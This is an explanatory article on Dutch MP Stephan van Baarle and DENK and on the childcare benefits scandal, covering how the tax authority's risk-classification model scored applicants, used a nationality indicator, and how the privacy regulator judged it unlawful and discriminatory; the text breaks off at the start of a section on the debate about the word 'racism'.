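# Stephan van Baarle on algorithmic risk selection in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

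## Stephan van Baarle, DENK and the childcare benefits scandal

Stephan van Baarle is a Dutch politician who has sat in the House of Representatives, the lower house of parliament, since 31 March 2021 and has led the party DENK since 3 August 2023. DENK campaigns mainly against discrimination and holds three of the House's 150 seats. The party regularly raises the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire), in which the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed the benefit it had paid them. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

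The scandal matters to a party like DENK because of how the tax authority used nationality. From 2013 to 2019 the authority used a self-learning algorithm to rank applications by their risk of being incorrect, and one factor was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The authority also kept records of second nationalities, which its staff looked up during fraud investigations. The cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021, about eleven weeks before Van Baarle took his seat. When he became an MP, the outline of the scandal was already public, but people were still arguing over who was to blame and how to repair the harm.

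### Paying first and checking later

Dutch parents pay for childcare themselves, and those who work or study can get part of the cost back as childcare benefit. The benefit covers between 33.3% and 96% of an hourly rate, depending on the parents' joint income and the number of children. The government caps the hourly rate and limits the hours to 230 a month per child. Parents pay the remainder, their "own contribution". About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined it for its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

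Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, paid, checked and reclaimed the money. Parents based their applications on very recent or future circumstances, such as next year's income. The office had to pay within eight weeks, so it paid an advance before anyone could check the claim. It checked later, often much later, and reclaimed whatever it judged the family should not have received. As the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out, politicians chose to pay first and check later when they designed the system, which left it open to abuse.

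Some reclaiming is unavoidable under such a scheme. A parent who gets a raise in June will owe some of the benefit back despite having done nothing wrong. The disaster came from a harsher rule that let the office take back the entire benefit if parents had not paid their full own contribution or could not show that they had. For example, a hypothetical family at the 96% rate with childcare costs of €10,000 a year receives €9,600 and owes the childcare centre €400. If the family doesn't pay the €400, the office reclaims €9,600. After three such years, the family owes the office €28,800.

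The 2005 act on means-tested benefits had no hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions in unreasonable cases. Parents who appealed lost, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, agreed with the tax authority's reading of the law. Only in October 2019 did the court reverse its position and rule that the authority could weigh proportionality case by case. Roughly 8,000 parents were penalised under the strict rules for small errors, such as a missing signature or an undeclared change in income.

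Debt collection made things worse. Dutch debtors could normally pay what they could afford for two years, after which the tax authority treated the rest as irrecoverable. Officials denied that arrangement to parents they labelled as having acted with "deliberate intent or gross negligence". An internal memorandum from 2016 recommended automatically giving this label to anyone with a childcare benefit debt above €3,000. The invented family would owe more than three times that amount for a single year. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary (junior minister) who released the memorandum in November 2020, said it was unclear whether staff had followed it.

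### From the "Bulgarian fraud" to the fall of the cabinet

Enforcement began to get harsher around 2011, and a separate scandal made it harsher still. In 2013 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported on what became known as the Bulgarian fraud. A gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at a Dutch address, opened bank accounts for them and claimed benefits in their names. The Bulgarians went home with a little cash and the gang kept the rest. More than 800 Bulgarians drew about four million euros between 2007 and 2013. The fraud had little to do with childcare, and the claims that RTL described were for healthcare and housing allowances.

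Frans Weekers, the responsible state secretary, survived a motion of no confidence with the support of the two governing parties and two small opposition parties. The House also demanded stricter fraud prevention, so its role in the scandal went beyond uncovering the tax authority's wrongs. DENK did not exist yet. Its two founders sat for the Labour Party, then one of the two governing parties, until November 2014.

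Later in 2013 the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team from several of its branches, to map and prevent organised abuse of benefits and taxes. Its eleventh case, nicknamed "CAF 11 Hawaii", concerned Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. A judge had found no fraud there in 2012, and visits to sixteen of its childminders in November 2013 found no evidence either. In April 2014 officials nevertheless classed 317 of its clients, almost all of them dual nationals, as fraudsters.

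The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these parents in August 2017 and recommended compensation, with little public effect. The case drew wide attention in September 2018, when RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on it. During 2019 the Socialist Party gathered 280 complaints through a hotline, the government appointed an advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner, and the Council of State reversed its case law. The privacy regulator published its report on nationality in July 2020. A parliamentary inquiry then concluded that the handling of childcare benefit had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and in January 2021 the cabinet resigned, two months before a scheduled election.

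According to Palmen's (2026) report to the House, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 69,577 parents had registered for recognition as victims by 31 December 2025, and the authorities had recognised 43,753 of them. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary who signed the report, had been an in-house lawyer at the tax authority. In 2017 she warned that the benefits office was acting unlawfully, but her warning changed nothing.

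There is serious doubt that all 43,753 recognised parents were victims. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC*, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the Ministry of Finance had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about it. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the findings and adds that the ministry will not ask for the money back. If those sources are right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims, which is close to an older, widely used estimate of 26,000. The figure of 20,000 is an estimate by insiders, and nobody has done a recount. It is safest to treat the official figure as the number of parents the State has recognised, which may be much higher than the number it wronged.

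### The risk model, the CAF investigations and the FSV register

Accounts of the scandal often conflate the risk-classification model, the CAF investigations and the FSV register. They were separate, and a parent could get into trouble through one without being affected by the others.

The risk-classification model was software that ranked applications for childcare and housing benefit by their estimated risk of being incorrect, so that the benefits office could assign its limited staff to the riskiest ones. Its nationality input was a yes/no field for Dutch nationality, and a Dutch citizen with a second passport counted as a "yes".

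CAF was a team of investigators who looked for "facilitators", meaning businesses that helped others to commit fraud. In childcare, that meant centres and childminding agencies. When the team suspected an agency, its customers came under suspicion too. Officials worked on an "80–20" assumption, that 80% of the parents in such a case were fraudulent and 20% innocent, but the tax authority had no figures to support this. CAF investigated some 630 agencies besides Dadim, and one estimate puts the number of families harmed in this way at about 2,200. The tax authority referred only about 200 of the people it had labelled fraudsters to the public prosecutor, and the prosecutions ended in 15 convictions and eight settlements. The claim that "the algorithm picked out people with two passports" confuses CAF's investigators with the software. Government auditors, whose findings the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens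 cites, established that employees had looked up applicants' nationality, including any second one, in CAF cases.

FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening) was a register in which tax authority staff recorded signals that someone might be committing fraud. The Dutch press called it a blacklist. It played no part in the model's ranking of applications, and it extended well beyond childcare to ordinary taxation.

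### DENK and its spokesmen

Tunahan Kuzu and Selçuk Öztürk founded DENK in February 2015, three months after leaving Labour in a dispute over proposals by its minister Lodewijk Asscher to monitor several Turkish Islamist organisations. The name means "think" in Dutch and "equal" in Turkish. The party draws most of its votes from Dutch people of Turkish and Moroccan descent. Its manifesto for the 2017 election called racism in the Netherlands institutional, well before the benefits scandal became news. DENK won three seats in that election and in each general election since, in 2021, 2023 and 2025.

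Van Baarle joined DENK at the start. From 2015 he worked as a policy officer for its group in the House of Representatives and ran the party's think tank, Statera. He also chaired the committee that wrote the 2017 manifesto. He entered the Rotterdam city council in March 2018 and led the party's group there until he moved to the House in the spring of 2021. In his official House profile, *Stephan van Baarle*, he answers a question about what drives him by mentioning equal opportunities and then says, "I cannot accept discrimination".

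Van Baarle was therefore party staff and a city councillor while the scandal was coming out. Parliamentary papers name MPs but not the people who help draft them, so nothing DENK put to the government before 31 March 2021 can be credited to him, though he may have contributed.

Farid Azarkan is usually the MP whose name does appear. A former chairman of an association of Moroccan Dutch people, he entered the House in 2017, became party leader in March 2020 and left politics in 2023. Until then he put many of DENK's questions and motions on benefits, while Van Baarle spoke on digital government and discrimination. Van Baarle's committee seats fit that division, since they have included the Interior and Social Affairs but not Finance, the ministry responsible for the tax authority. His best-known success from those years also fits it. This was a 2022 motion asking for undercover inspectors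 to test whether companies discriminate when they choose interns. The risk model was both a piece of digital government and a possible case of discrimination, which is one reason people credit Van Baarle with things that Azarkan said.

Van Baarle became leader in August 2023 but did not take over the benefits file permanently. The Tweede Kamer's official list, *DENK (DENK)*, includes two other MPs, Ismail El Abassi and Doğukan Ergin, who both arrived after the 2023 election. Ergin has lately signed the party's questions about repairing the damage. As leader, Van Baarle is politically responsible for these questions, but Ergin wrote them.

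### What a party with three seats can do

Written questions are the easiest tool, because any MP can submit them alone and the government is supposed to answer within three weeks. Ergin submitted a set about the recovery operation on 28 November 2025, and the reply in the records of the Tweede Kamer (the House) is dated 17 December, nineteen days later. Such answers rarely change policy by themselves, but they put figures and admissions on paper that other MPs, journalists and lawyers can use.

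DENK MPs also submit questions jointly with larger parties, which makes the questions harder to ignore. On 3 December 2026, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the state secretary, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, about a court ruling that the State is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Inge van Dijk sits for the Christian Democrats (CDA) and Mathlouti for the liberal D66.

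A debate needs more support. Any MP can request one, but a majority must agree before it goes on the agenda. An MP backed by thirty members can get a lower-priority debate, which may wait for months. DENK has three MPs, so it needs 27 members from other parties to reach thirty.

The House's best-known tool is the motion, a short text in which it asks the government to do something or states an opinion. An MP proposes the motion during a debate, and the minister gives advice on it before the vote. "Advised against" (ontraden) means that the government does not want the motion. "Left to the House" (oordeel Kamer) is in practice close to approval, despite its neutral wording, because coalition parties take it to mean that the government can accept the text. The advice does not bind MPs, who sometimes adopt a motion the minister advised against and sometimes reject one left to them.

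DENK has three seats, so its motions pass only if much larger parties support them. Those seats make no difference in most votes, but they can decide a close one. In November 2026 the House adopted the government's tax plan by 76 votes to 74, and DENK's support was decisive, according to de Kanttekening's *Islamofobe complottheorieën over deal met Denk* (2026). If its three members had voted against the plan, it would have failed by 73 to 77.

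The government is not legally bound to carry out a motion, even one the House has adopted. In November 2010, for example, years before the benefits scandal became public, the House adopted a motion asking the government to recover money from fraudulent childminding agencies and to spare parents who had acted in good faith. Henk Kamp, then Minister of Social Affairs, wrote back that the law did not allow this and that the parents should take their agency to court.

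## How the tax authority's risk model selected applications for checks

Much of what outsiders know about the risk-classification model became public because an MP asked for it. On 27 October 2021, the day after Amnesty International released *Xenofobe machines* (2021), a highly critical report on the model, Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party asked the government to make the system public. Van Huffelen answered a month later with more than seventy documents and an explanatory letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

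The benefits office ran the risk model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, when it moved the staff to a backlog of objections and complaints. It retired the model for good in July 2020 because the model did not meet the requirements of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

### One monthly run

Before each monthly payment, the office's computer system drew up a draft decision for every claimant. The draft gave the total benefit for the year, based on what the office then knew about income, household, and rent or childcare hours. The office loaded these drafts into the model, separately for childcare and housing benefit, and added any other data the indicators required, such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address for childcare benefit.

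The model gave each application a score from 0 to 1, with 1 as the highest estimated risk of an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The office took its cases from the top of the ranking, but a high score did not always lead to a check. Van Huffelen explained in a second letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) of 8 December, that the office skipped applications in which nothing had changed, those it had recently checked and those already under objection.

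Accounts differ on how many of the highest-scoring applications staff checked. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores. It also cites the benefits office's statement that staff checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below that. Van Huffelen wrote that the number depended on how many staff were available. Her account fits the totals better, because the office checked about 26,000 childcare applications in the 71 months from January 2014 to November 2019, or some 370 a month, and so cannot have kept to a fixed 100 throughout.

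The staff who did the checks saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They received only a citizen service number (burgerservicenummer), the personal number Dutch authorities use to identify people, according to Azarkan and De Vries's *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2022), a set of written questions with answers by Van Huffelen's successor, Aukje de Vries. They could still look up the applicant's nationality in the benefits system. Hiding the score kept it from influencing their judgement, but it also meant they could not tell a parent what looked wrong. In a 2021 pilot of a successor model on 500 housing benefit applications, staff knew the reason for the selection and passed it on.

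Staff checked selected applications against the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed incorrect. The model did not determine entitlement. New applicants got no money during the check, which could take one to several months. People who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount, but any increase they had requested had to wait.

### What the checks led to

The ministry's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published in January 2024, covers the 26,054 childcare checks from 2014 to 2019. Staff stopped the benefit in 39% of the checks, lowered it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. The average benefit before a check was €9,971 a year, and the average reduction was €4,488. In 12% of cases the parent later received the "deliberate intent or gross negligence" label, though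 other checks may have been the cause.

The ministry hired the consultancy PwC in 2022 to trace the use of the scores. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) concludes that the reductions spared more than 60,000 recipients of childcare or housing benefit a later repayment. That assumes the reductions were justified, and many may not have been. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases in which staff stopped childcare benefit, they had requested documents but sent no reminder. Van Huffelen acknowledged that the office wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send documents or when the office failed to record them properly.

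*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office, compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 that the office had picked because the benefit was high. It found no sign that staff had treated the model's cases more harshly. When parents did not respond, or not fully, staff sent a reminder to 71 of 221 in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the other. The study did not assess whether the model had picked the right people. On this evidence, the model mattered because it decided who went through a harsh process, which was about as harsh for those picked for their high benefits.

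### Training on the office's own cases

Staff of the benefits office built the model in a hurry because the House wanted measures against fraud, according to PwC. They gave the software a list of possible indicators and a set of old applications that the office had already judged correct or incorrect. The software then calculated which indicators best separated the correct applications from the incorrect ones.

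One indicator was the distance between home and the childcare centre. If applications with a long distance were wrong more often, the software set a cut-off, for example 10 kilometres, and raised the risk score of applications beyond it. The more sharply an indicator separated correct from incorrect applications, the more it counted. Values typical of correct applications lowered the score. A small contribution by parents to their childcare bill counted heavily, because staff had often found errors in such claims. Parents on the lowest incomes pay the smallest share of the bill, so this indicator tended to raise their scores.

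The model also combined indicators. For example, it used the number of residents at an address together with the number of children, because two residents could be a single parent and a child, which is normal for a childcare claim, or two adults without children, which is not. The model relied on correlations, and nobody established beforehand whether an indicator had anything to do with the cause of the errors.

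The office regularly added new examples to the model's training data. Many were applications that staff had checked because the model selected them, and some were applications that the office had picked at random. The original training data also included cases from the predecessor of FSV, the register of fraud signals. The register had no automatic connection to the model, but about half of the people in FSV were on the office's "watchlist" (toezichtlijst). Staff manually reviewed every application or change from people on that list, and the office later added the results to the training data.

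A model trained on its own selections can reinforce a skew. Suppose two groups of 10,000 parents both make mistakes in 10% of their applications, and the office checks 900 parents from group A and 100 from group B. It will find about 90 errors in group A and 10 in group B. If it kept only the errors as examples, nine out of ten would come from group A. The next version of the model would rank group A even higher, although both groups make mistakes equally often.

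The benefits office also kept the correct applications, which helps against this. In the example, 810 correct applications from group A would show that its error rate was only 10%. Similarly, according to the Ministerie van Financiën, the Dutch-nationality indicator lost influence over the years because the model received more and more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality.

Keeping correct applications in the examples does not help with errors that nobody looks for. If staff rarely check group B, a mistake that is common there may never enter the examples, and the model will keep selecting group A for checks. In a random sample, every application has the same chance of a check, so the office can compare the groups fairly. It can also see how many faulty applications the model missed. A Ministerie van Financiën note on a later housing benefit pilot gives this as the reason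 a test for bias needs a random sample. Van Huffelen did not say how many of the old model's examples were random. A parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy concluded in 2024 that the model had no statistical correction for bias.

Random sampling does not correct wrong labels, however. If staff stopped a benefit because a parent had not answered a letter, that application could be labelled "incorrect". Any group that answered official letters less often would then look riskier than it was.

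### The Dutch-nationality indicator

Van Huffelen said the office had included nationality in 2013 because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in its staff's experience, people without Dutch nationality had trouble applying and made more mistakes. Seven months later, De Vries told Azarkan that the reason could no longer be traced because nobody had recorded why the office chose its indicators. Van Huffelen's explanation fits the timing, but it is a reconstruction. The deputy ombudsman had questioned the indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the office's explanation, concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice.

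A "no" on Dutch nationality raised the score, by an amount that depended on the other indicators. It was never enough by itself to get an application selected. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight of the model's scorecards, which list the points for each value of each indicator. The scorecard of May 2018 has this line for nationality:

| Value in the nationality field | Points |
|---|---|
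| 1, missing or unknown | 8 |
| 0 | −1 |

In this line, 1 seems to mean "not Dutch" and 0 "Dutch", though one would expect the reverse. The director of the benefits office told the regulator that *not* being Dutch raised the risk, and Van Huffelen wrote the same. If more points meant more risk, as the regulator's description of the scorecards implies, a non-Dutch applicant got nine points more than an otherwise identical Dutch applicant, and so did anyone whose nationality was missing or unknown. The effect of nine points on the final score depends on the formula that turned the total into a number between 0 and 1.

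The model scored Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch, and the regulator found no separate indicator for a second nationality on the scorecards. It also found no indicator for lawful residence, although the law requires foreign applicants to be lawfully resident.

The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors. The indicator still had a little predictive value in the housing model, and the office removed it from that model after April 2019. The regulator later judged the indicator's use for childcare benefit unlawful and discriminatory.

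### Who the model selected

In April 2022 the ministry published an analysis of the people whom staff had checked, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. It counted about 92,000 checks on 79,000 people. About 66,000 of the checks were for housing benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. It also compared the selected group with everyone who received the benefit, using one monthly run from the middle of each year from 2015 to 2019. There are no usable data for 2013, and for 2014 the ministry could recover only the number of checks, not the characteristics of the people checked.

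| | Childcare: selected | Childcare: all | Housing: selected | Housing: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% | 31% | 7% |
| Average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |
| Without a partner | 77% | 14% | not given | not given |

The incomes are the applicant's for childcare benefit and the whole household's for housing benefit. Selected childcare applicants averaged 1.8 children, the same as the rest, but claimed far more hours of care. Some of the housing indicators were technical, such as whether the rent was divisible by ten. This was true of 42% of the selected housing applications, against 6% overall, and may have suggested that the tenant had guessed the rent instead of copying it from the contract.

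The nationality shares suggest that childcare applicants without Dutch nationality were about 6.4 times as likely to be selected for a check as those with it. If the office selected 1,000 of 100,000 applicants, it would select 210 of the 4,000 without Dutch nationality (5.25%) and 790 of the 96,000 with it (0.82%). The same calculation for housing benefit gives a ratio of about 6.0.

Because the published percentages are rounded and one is only 4%, the true ratio for childcare could be anywhere from about 5.5 to 7.6. The ratio also does not measure the effect of the nationality indicator alone. Applicants without Dutch nationality may also have had lower incomes or been single more often, which raised their scores too. Isolating the indicator's effect would require running the model again with only the nationality field changed, which the ministry considers impossible. The ministry believes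 that most selected people would still have been in the highest risk group if one of their characteristics had been different.

An older analysis also showed a nationality gap after the office removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in 2018. In November 2019, the office examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year for Donner's advisory committee. Of those applicants, 21.2% did not have Dutch nationality, against 4.5% of the rest, an odds ratio of about 5.7. The analysis covered only one month and looked at scores instead of completed checks.

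One possible reason is the age of the citizen service number, which both models used. According to the office's own privacy assessment, this indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The median age of the number was two years for selected childcare applicants and 28 years for all applicants. For housing benefit, the medians were two and 22 years. The indicator could also affect some dual nationals, because an immigrant who became a Dutch citizen counted as Dutch in the nationality field but could still have a fairly new number, unlike someone born in the Netherlands with two nationalities. When De Vries presented the analysis in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), she acknowledged that the indicator could be linked to nationality and informed the privacy regulator.

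### Demography or ethnic profiling

The ministry explains part of the skew by noting that people with low incomes receive the highest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. It would therefore expect a system for preventing large repayments to select many of them. This explanation is incomplete, because the size of a benefit affects how much an error costs, while the model estimated how likely an error was. Van Huffelen herself wrote that she could not rule out bias in the model or in the way the office used it.

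Amnesty International considers the same system ethnic profiling. It argues that the office would not have made nationality a risk factor unless it assumed that people of some origins were more inclined to break the rules. It adds that the model affected people with low incomes more often and more severely, and that many of them belonged to ethnic minorities, so discrimination by origin and by class reinforced each other. It also objects to the secrecy, because staff could not see what produced a high score and parents could not defend themselves against a suspicion that nobody would explain.

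The two accounts are partly about different questions. Demography may explain why so many selected parents were poor, but it cannot justify scoring them on whether they were Dutch. Amnesty's objection to using nationality stands even if the indicator changed few selections. Its claim about motive is harder to establish, since no record of the reasons survives and staff may have expected honest mistakes as well as fraud. The indicator also did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, so a German and a Bulgarian got the same points.

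### Other uses of the scores

The tax authority also used the model's scores, which estimated the risk of a mistake, in fraud investigations. In December 2021 Van Huffelen told the House that CAF investigations had not used the model. De Vries corrected this in April 2022 and later told Azarkan, who had asked about it, that her predecessor had not known. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had already published the information in its July 2020 report, which quoted a written statement from the tax authority that CAF used the scores to see whether a fraud signal involved many high-risk applications. While the model included nationality, a non-Dutch applicant could therefore look more suspicious in a fraud investigation too.

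PwC tried to establish how often this happened. The benefits office had a screening team that assessed signals of organised fraud in short reports called quick scans. The team used risk scores in 41 of the 79 quick scans that PwC examined, which covered more than 9,000 people. In three of them, concerning 139 people, the team recommended an investigation partly because of the scores. In another case the office named the scores as a reason for investigating 41 people, and 15 of them lost at least one benefit.

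The office also used the scores to choose addresses for joint inspections with other public bodies, under the Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams (the national steering group for intervention teams). It selected 107 addresses at least partly because of a risk score, 56 of them for that reason alone. An inspection went ahead only if at least two of the participating bodies had picked the same address. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), which presents PwC's findings to the House, reports that benefits changed at 11 of the 107 addresses.

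PwC found one case in which the office used a score to help decide whether to investigate someone after a signal about terrorism financing. The signal came from the Financieel Expertise Centrum, a partnership of public bodies against financial crime. The office did not share the results of its investigation with the partnership. PwC found no evidence that scores had gone to other organisations, and staff said they refused such requests. Colleagues within the benefits office got scores when they asked, but nobody recorded those requests. PwC did not search individual employees' mailboxes and could not establish conclusively how widely the scores had spread.

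## What the privacy regulator found, and the dispute over calling it racism

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens began investigating because of a tip in April 2017 that the benefits office kept the second nationalities of Dutch childcare benefit applicants in Excel files and might be using nationality to choose whom to check. A similar tip followed in July. That month the tax authority assured the regulator in writing that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality.

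When inspectors visited the benefits office in Utrecht on 25 April 2019, its director conceded that the first assurance was incorrect and the second not entirely complete. The inspectors checked the payment system that day and found the record of a person listed as both Dutch and Turkish.

In its July 2020 report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the office had used nationality unlawfully in three ways, two of which were also discriminatory. It did not object to the office using nationality to decide who qualified for the benefit. Foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and the rules for that differ by nationality. For example, an EU citizen must be registered with a Dutch municipality, while most other foreigners need a residence permit.

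Beyond that, the office could use nationality only if its public task made this necessary. The harm to the people concerned had to be proportionate to the aim, and there had to be no less intrusive way to achieve it.

### Stored second nationalities

Until 6 January 2014 the Dutch population register listed the other nationalities of Dutch citizens, and the benefits office copied them into its payment system. The register that replaced it lists Dutch citizens only as Dutch. The office therefore stopped receiving second nationalities, but it kept the ones it already had.

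On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the system held records on 1.4 million people with dual nationality. The tax authority could not establish how many of them were Dutch citizens who had applied for childcare benefit, so the figure is not a count of affected parents. By January 2020 the office had deleted most of the data, but 110,000 Dutch citizens were still listed with a second nationality, and 3,400 of them had applied for childcare benefit. In April about 370 were left, including six past or present applicants. The tax authority reported in July that it had removed all the old records.

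Keeping this information was unlawful because the office did not need it. A second nationality does not affect a Dutch citizen's eligibility. The regulator did not test the storage for discrimination, probably because its test requires a disadvantage, and storing the information disadvantages nobody until someone uses it. Staff did use it in fraud investigations, and the regulator assessed that use separately.

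### Testing the Dutch-nationality indicator

The regulator could document that the risk model used the Dutch-nationality indicator from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, but it had no records of how it trained the model before March 2016.

To decide whether the indicator was discriminatory, the regulator asked four questions. Take two invented mothers in Utrecht, one Dutch and one German, with the same income and the same childcare costs:

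1. **Are the cases comparable?** Yes. Both women are applying for the same benefit, and they differ only in nationality.
2. **Did the office distinguish between them?** Yes. The model recorded one as Dutch and the other as not Dutch.
3. **Did this put one of them at a disadvantage?** Yes. The German mother got a higher risk score, so she was more likely to face a manual check, which could delay her money.
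4. **Was there an objective justification?** No. The German mother is registered in Utrecht and has the same right to the benefit as the Dutch mother. The office had to prove that the distinction was reasonable and proportionate, and it failed to do so.

The regulator also described a less intrusive alternative. The office could have used a single yes-or-no indicator for whether an applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or a citizen of another country with a valid residence permit. Both mothers would then have got the same answer. Because this option existed, the actual indicator was unnecessary and therefore unlawful, as well as discriminatory.

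The model looked for mistakes of any kind, and the office believed that people without Dutch nationality made more of them. The alternative would pick out people without a right to the benefit, so one could object that it would not do the same job. But in *Risicoprofilering via nieuwe technologieën*, a position paper for the House, Van der Linden argues that a statistical link is not enough for an authority to select people for checks by a protected characteristic, and that the underlying law must make that characteristic relevant. Van der Linden teaches at Tilburg University and advises the tax authority, but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

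*Gelijk recht doen* (Houtzager and Verbeek, 2022), a study for a Senate inquiry into discrimination, makes a similar distinction. Nationality can be a legitimate indicator if lawful residence is a condition for a benefit, but using it can be unlawful if nationality is unrelated to the core of the decision. The Dutch-nationality indicator was poorly suited even to checking lawful residence, because it raised the scores of lawful and unlawful residents alike.

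### Nationality in fraud searches

The third violation concerned several practices in the search for organised fraud. In July 2013 an employee ordered a monthly list of the nationalities of everyone involved in a benefit application. The office wanted to see whether applications from any one nationality were rising, which it thought could point to organised abuse when combined with other signs. The regulator objected that the office had drawn up these lists for every nationality without a concrete reason.

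Staff also requested nationalities when they received a signal about, for example, a childminding agency. They ran a search on the applicants involved and summarised the results in short reports called quick scans. The tax authority said that a shared nationality could show that a group was "homogeneous", which in its experience could indicate organised abuse. The regulator found no evidence that this information had ever helped an investigation.

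Between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019, the office ran 213 such queries. Each returned applicants' nationalities, even if the employee hadn't asked for them, because nationality was a standard field in the template. Some queries covered a few dozen applicants and others several hundred, and nobody counted how many different people they included. Management formally ended the practice in June 2019.

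In two cases in 2014, staff searched for everyone of a particular nationality:

| | "Arena" | "Beilen" |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Ghanaian | Bulgarian |
| Original signal | False deductions for donations in 120 to 150 tax returns | Two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud case were active again |
| Childcare benefit applicants in the results | 6,047 | 363 |

The Arena search covered anyone with Ghanaian nationality, which could include Dutch citizens with dual nationality. The tax returns had come from one internet address, which investigators linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. They suspected that someone was taking advantage of Ghanaians, not that the Ghanaians were the organisers. The regulator never learned why this led to a search of all Ghanaian applicants. The staff who analysed the results found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and thought the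 neighbourhood was a more likely explanation. The tax authority later called the search disproportionate. It also said it had not investigated the Ghanaian applicants further, but the regulator could not verify this.

In the Beilen case, the office classed 246 of the 363 Bulgarian applicants as risky and decided to send them a letter.

The regulator judged these two searches by a stricter standard. Governments usually have some freedom to treat groups differently in social security, but the European Court of Human Rights requires "very weighty reasons" for distinctions it considers suspect. The regulator considered the searches suspect because each targeted a single nationality instead of everyone without a Dutch passport. The office had no such reasons, since it could not even show that the searches were necessary. The regulator called this use of nationality extremely improper.

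It is less clear why the regulator did not apply the stricter standard to the risk model too. The regulator itself summarized the court's case law as requiring very weighty reasons for any difference in treatment based on nationality. The stricter standard would not have changed the outcome, since the indicator had already failed the milder test.

### Missing records and later fines

The regulator examined only childcare benefit, although the office also handled housing benefit, healthcare benefit and a supplementary child benefit. In June 2020, weeks before the report came out, the tax authority disclosed another weekly query that included nationality. The regulator left this query out to avoid delaying publication. For the same reason, it did not follow the state secretary's suggestion in May to extend the investigation to the rest of the tax authority.

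The employee responsible for the monthly nationality lists said he had deleted all his queries because of the GDPR. Only one result survived, in a staff member's own files. The regulator therefore could not establish whether the office had run the query every month, when it had stopped, or what staff had done with the results. It also could not rule out that the lists had included the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which had been requested in the original order.

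The regulator later imposed fines in two separate cases. On 7 December 2021 it announced a fine of €2.75 million for the benefits office's unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality. On 12 April 2022 it announced a fine of €3.7 million for the tax authority's illegal processing of personal data in FSV, the register of fraud signals.

### Why the regulator did not find racial discrimination

The regulator found discrimination by nationality, but concluded that racial discrimination was "insufficiently shown". Nationality is a legal status, and a Dutch citizen can have any ethnic origin. The regulator would have treated nationality as ethnic data if the office had used it to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or could reasonably have foreseen that result. It found no proof of either. Staff had written about "ethnicity" in two internal email exchanges, but the tax authority said they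 meant nationality.

An appendix to the report goes further and argues that the office could not have engaged in ethnic profiling, as the GDPR uses the terms, because it had no data on race or ethnic origin. This argument is weak because a model can single out people of foreign origin without any field for origin, as Van der Linden shows with an invented example. The model in the example uses a person's age and the number of days since they first registered with a municipality. For someone born in the Netherlands the two are nearly equal, while for an immigrant they can be decades apart. The benefits office's model included a similar variable, the age of the citizen service number.

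The lack of ethnic data also makes discrimination harder to detect. Van der Linden points out that an authority needs to know the protected characteristic to check whether other indicators are standing in for it.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints, took a different view from the regulator. After a preliminary investigation, it concluded in September 2022 that there was a presumption of discrimination based on origin, which the tax authority would have to rebut in individual cases.

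### Van Baarle and Brekelmans on the word "racism"

Van Baarle explained what he means by racism in a debate about a different agency, the immigration service (IND). DENK had requested the debate, which took place on 15 September 2022 in a nearly empty chamber. Only Van Baarle, Ruben Brekelmans of the liberal-conservative VVD and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 spoke for their parties.

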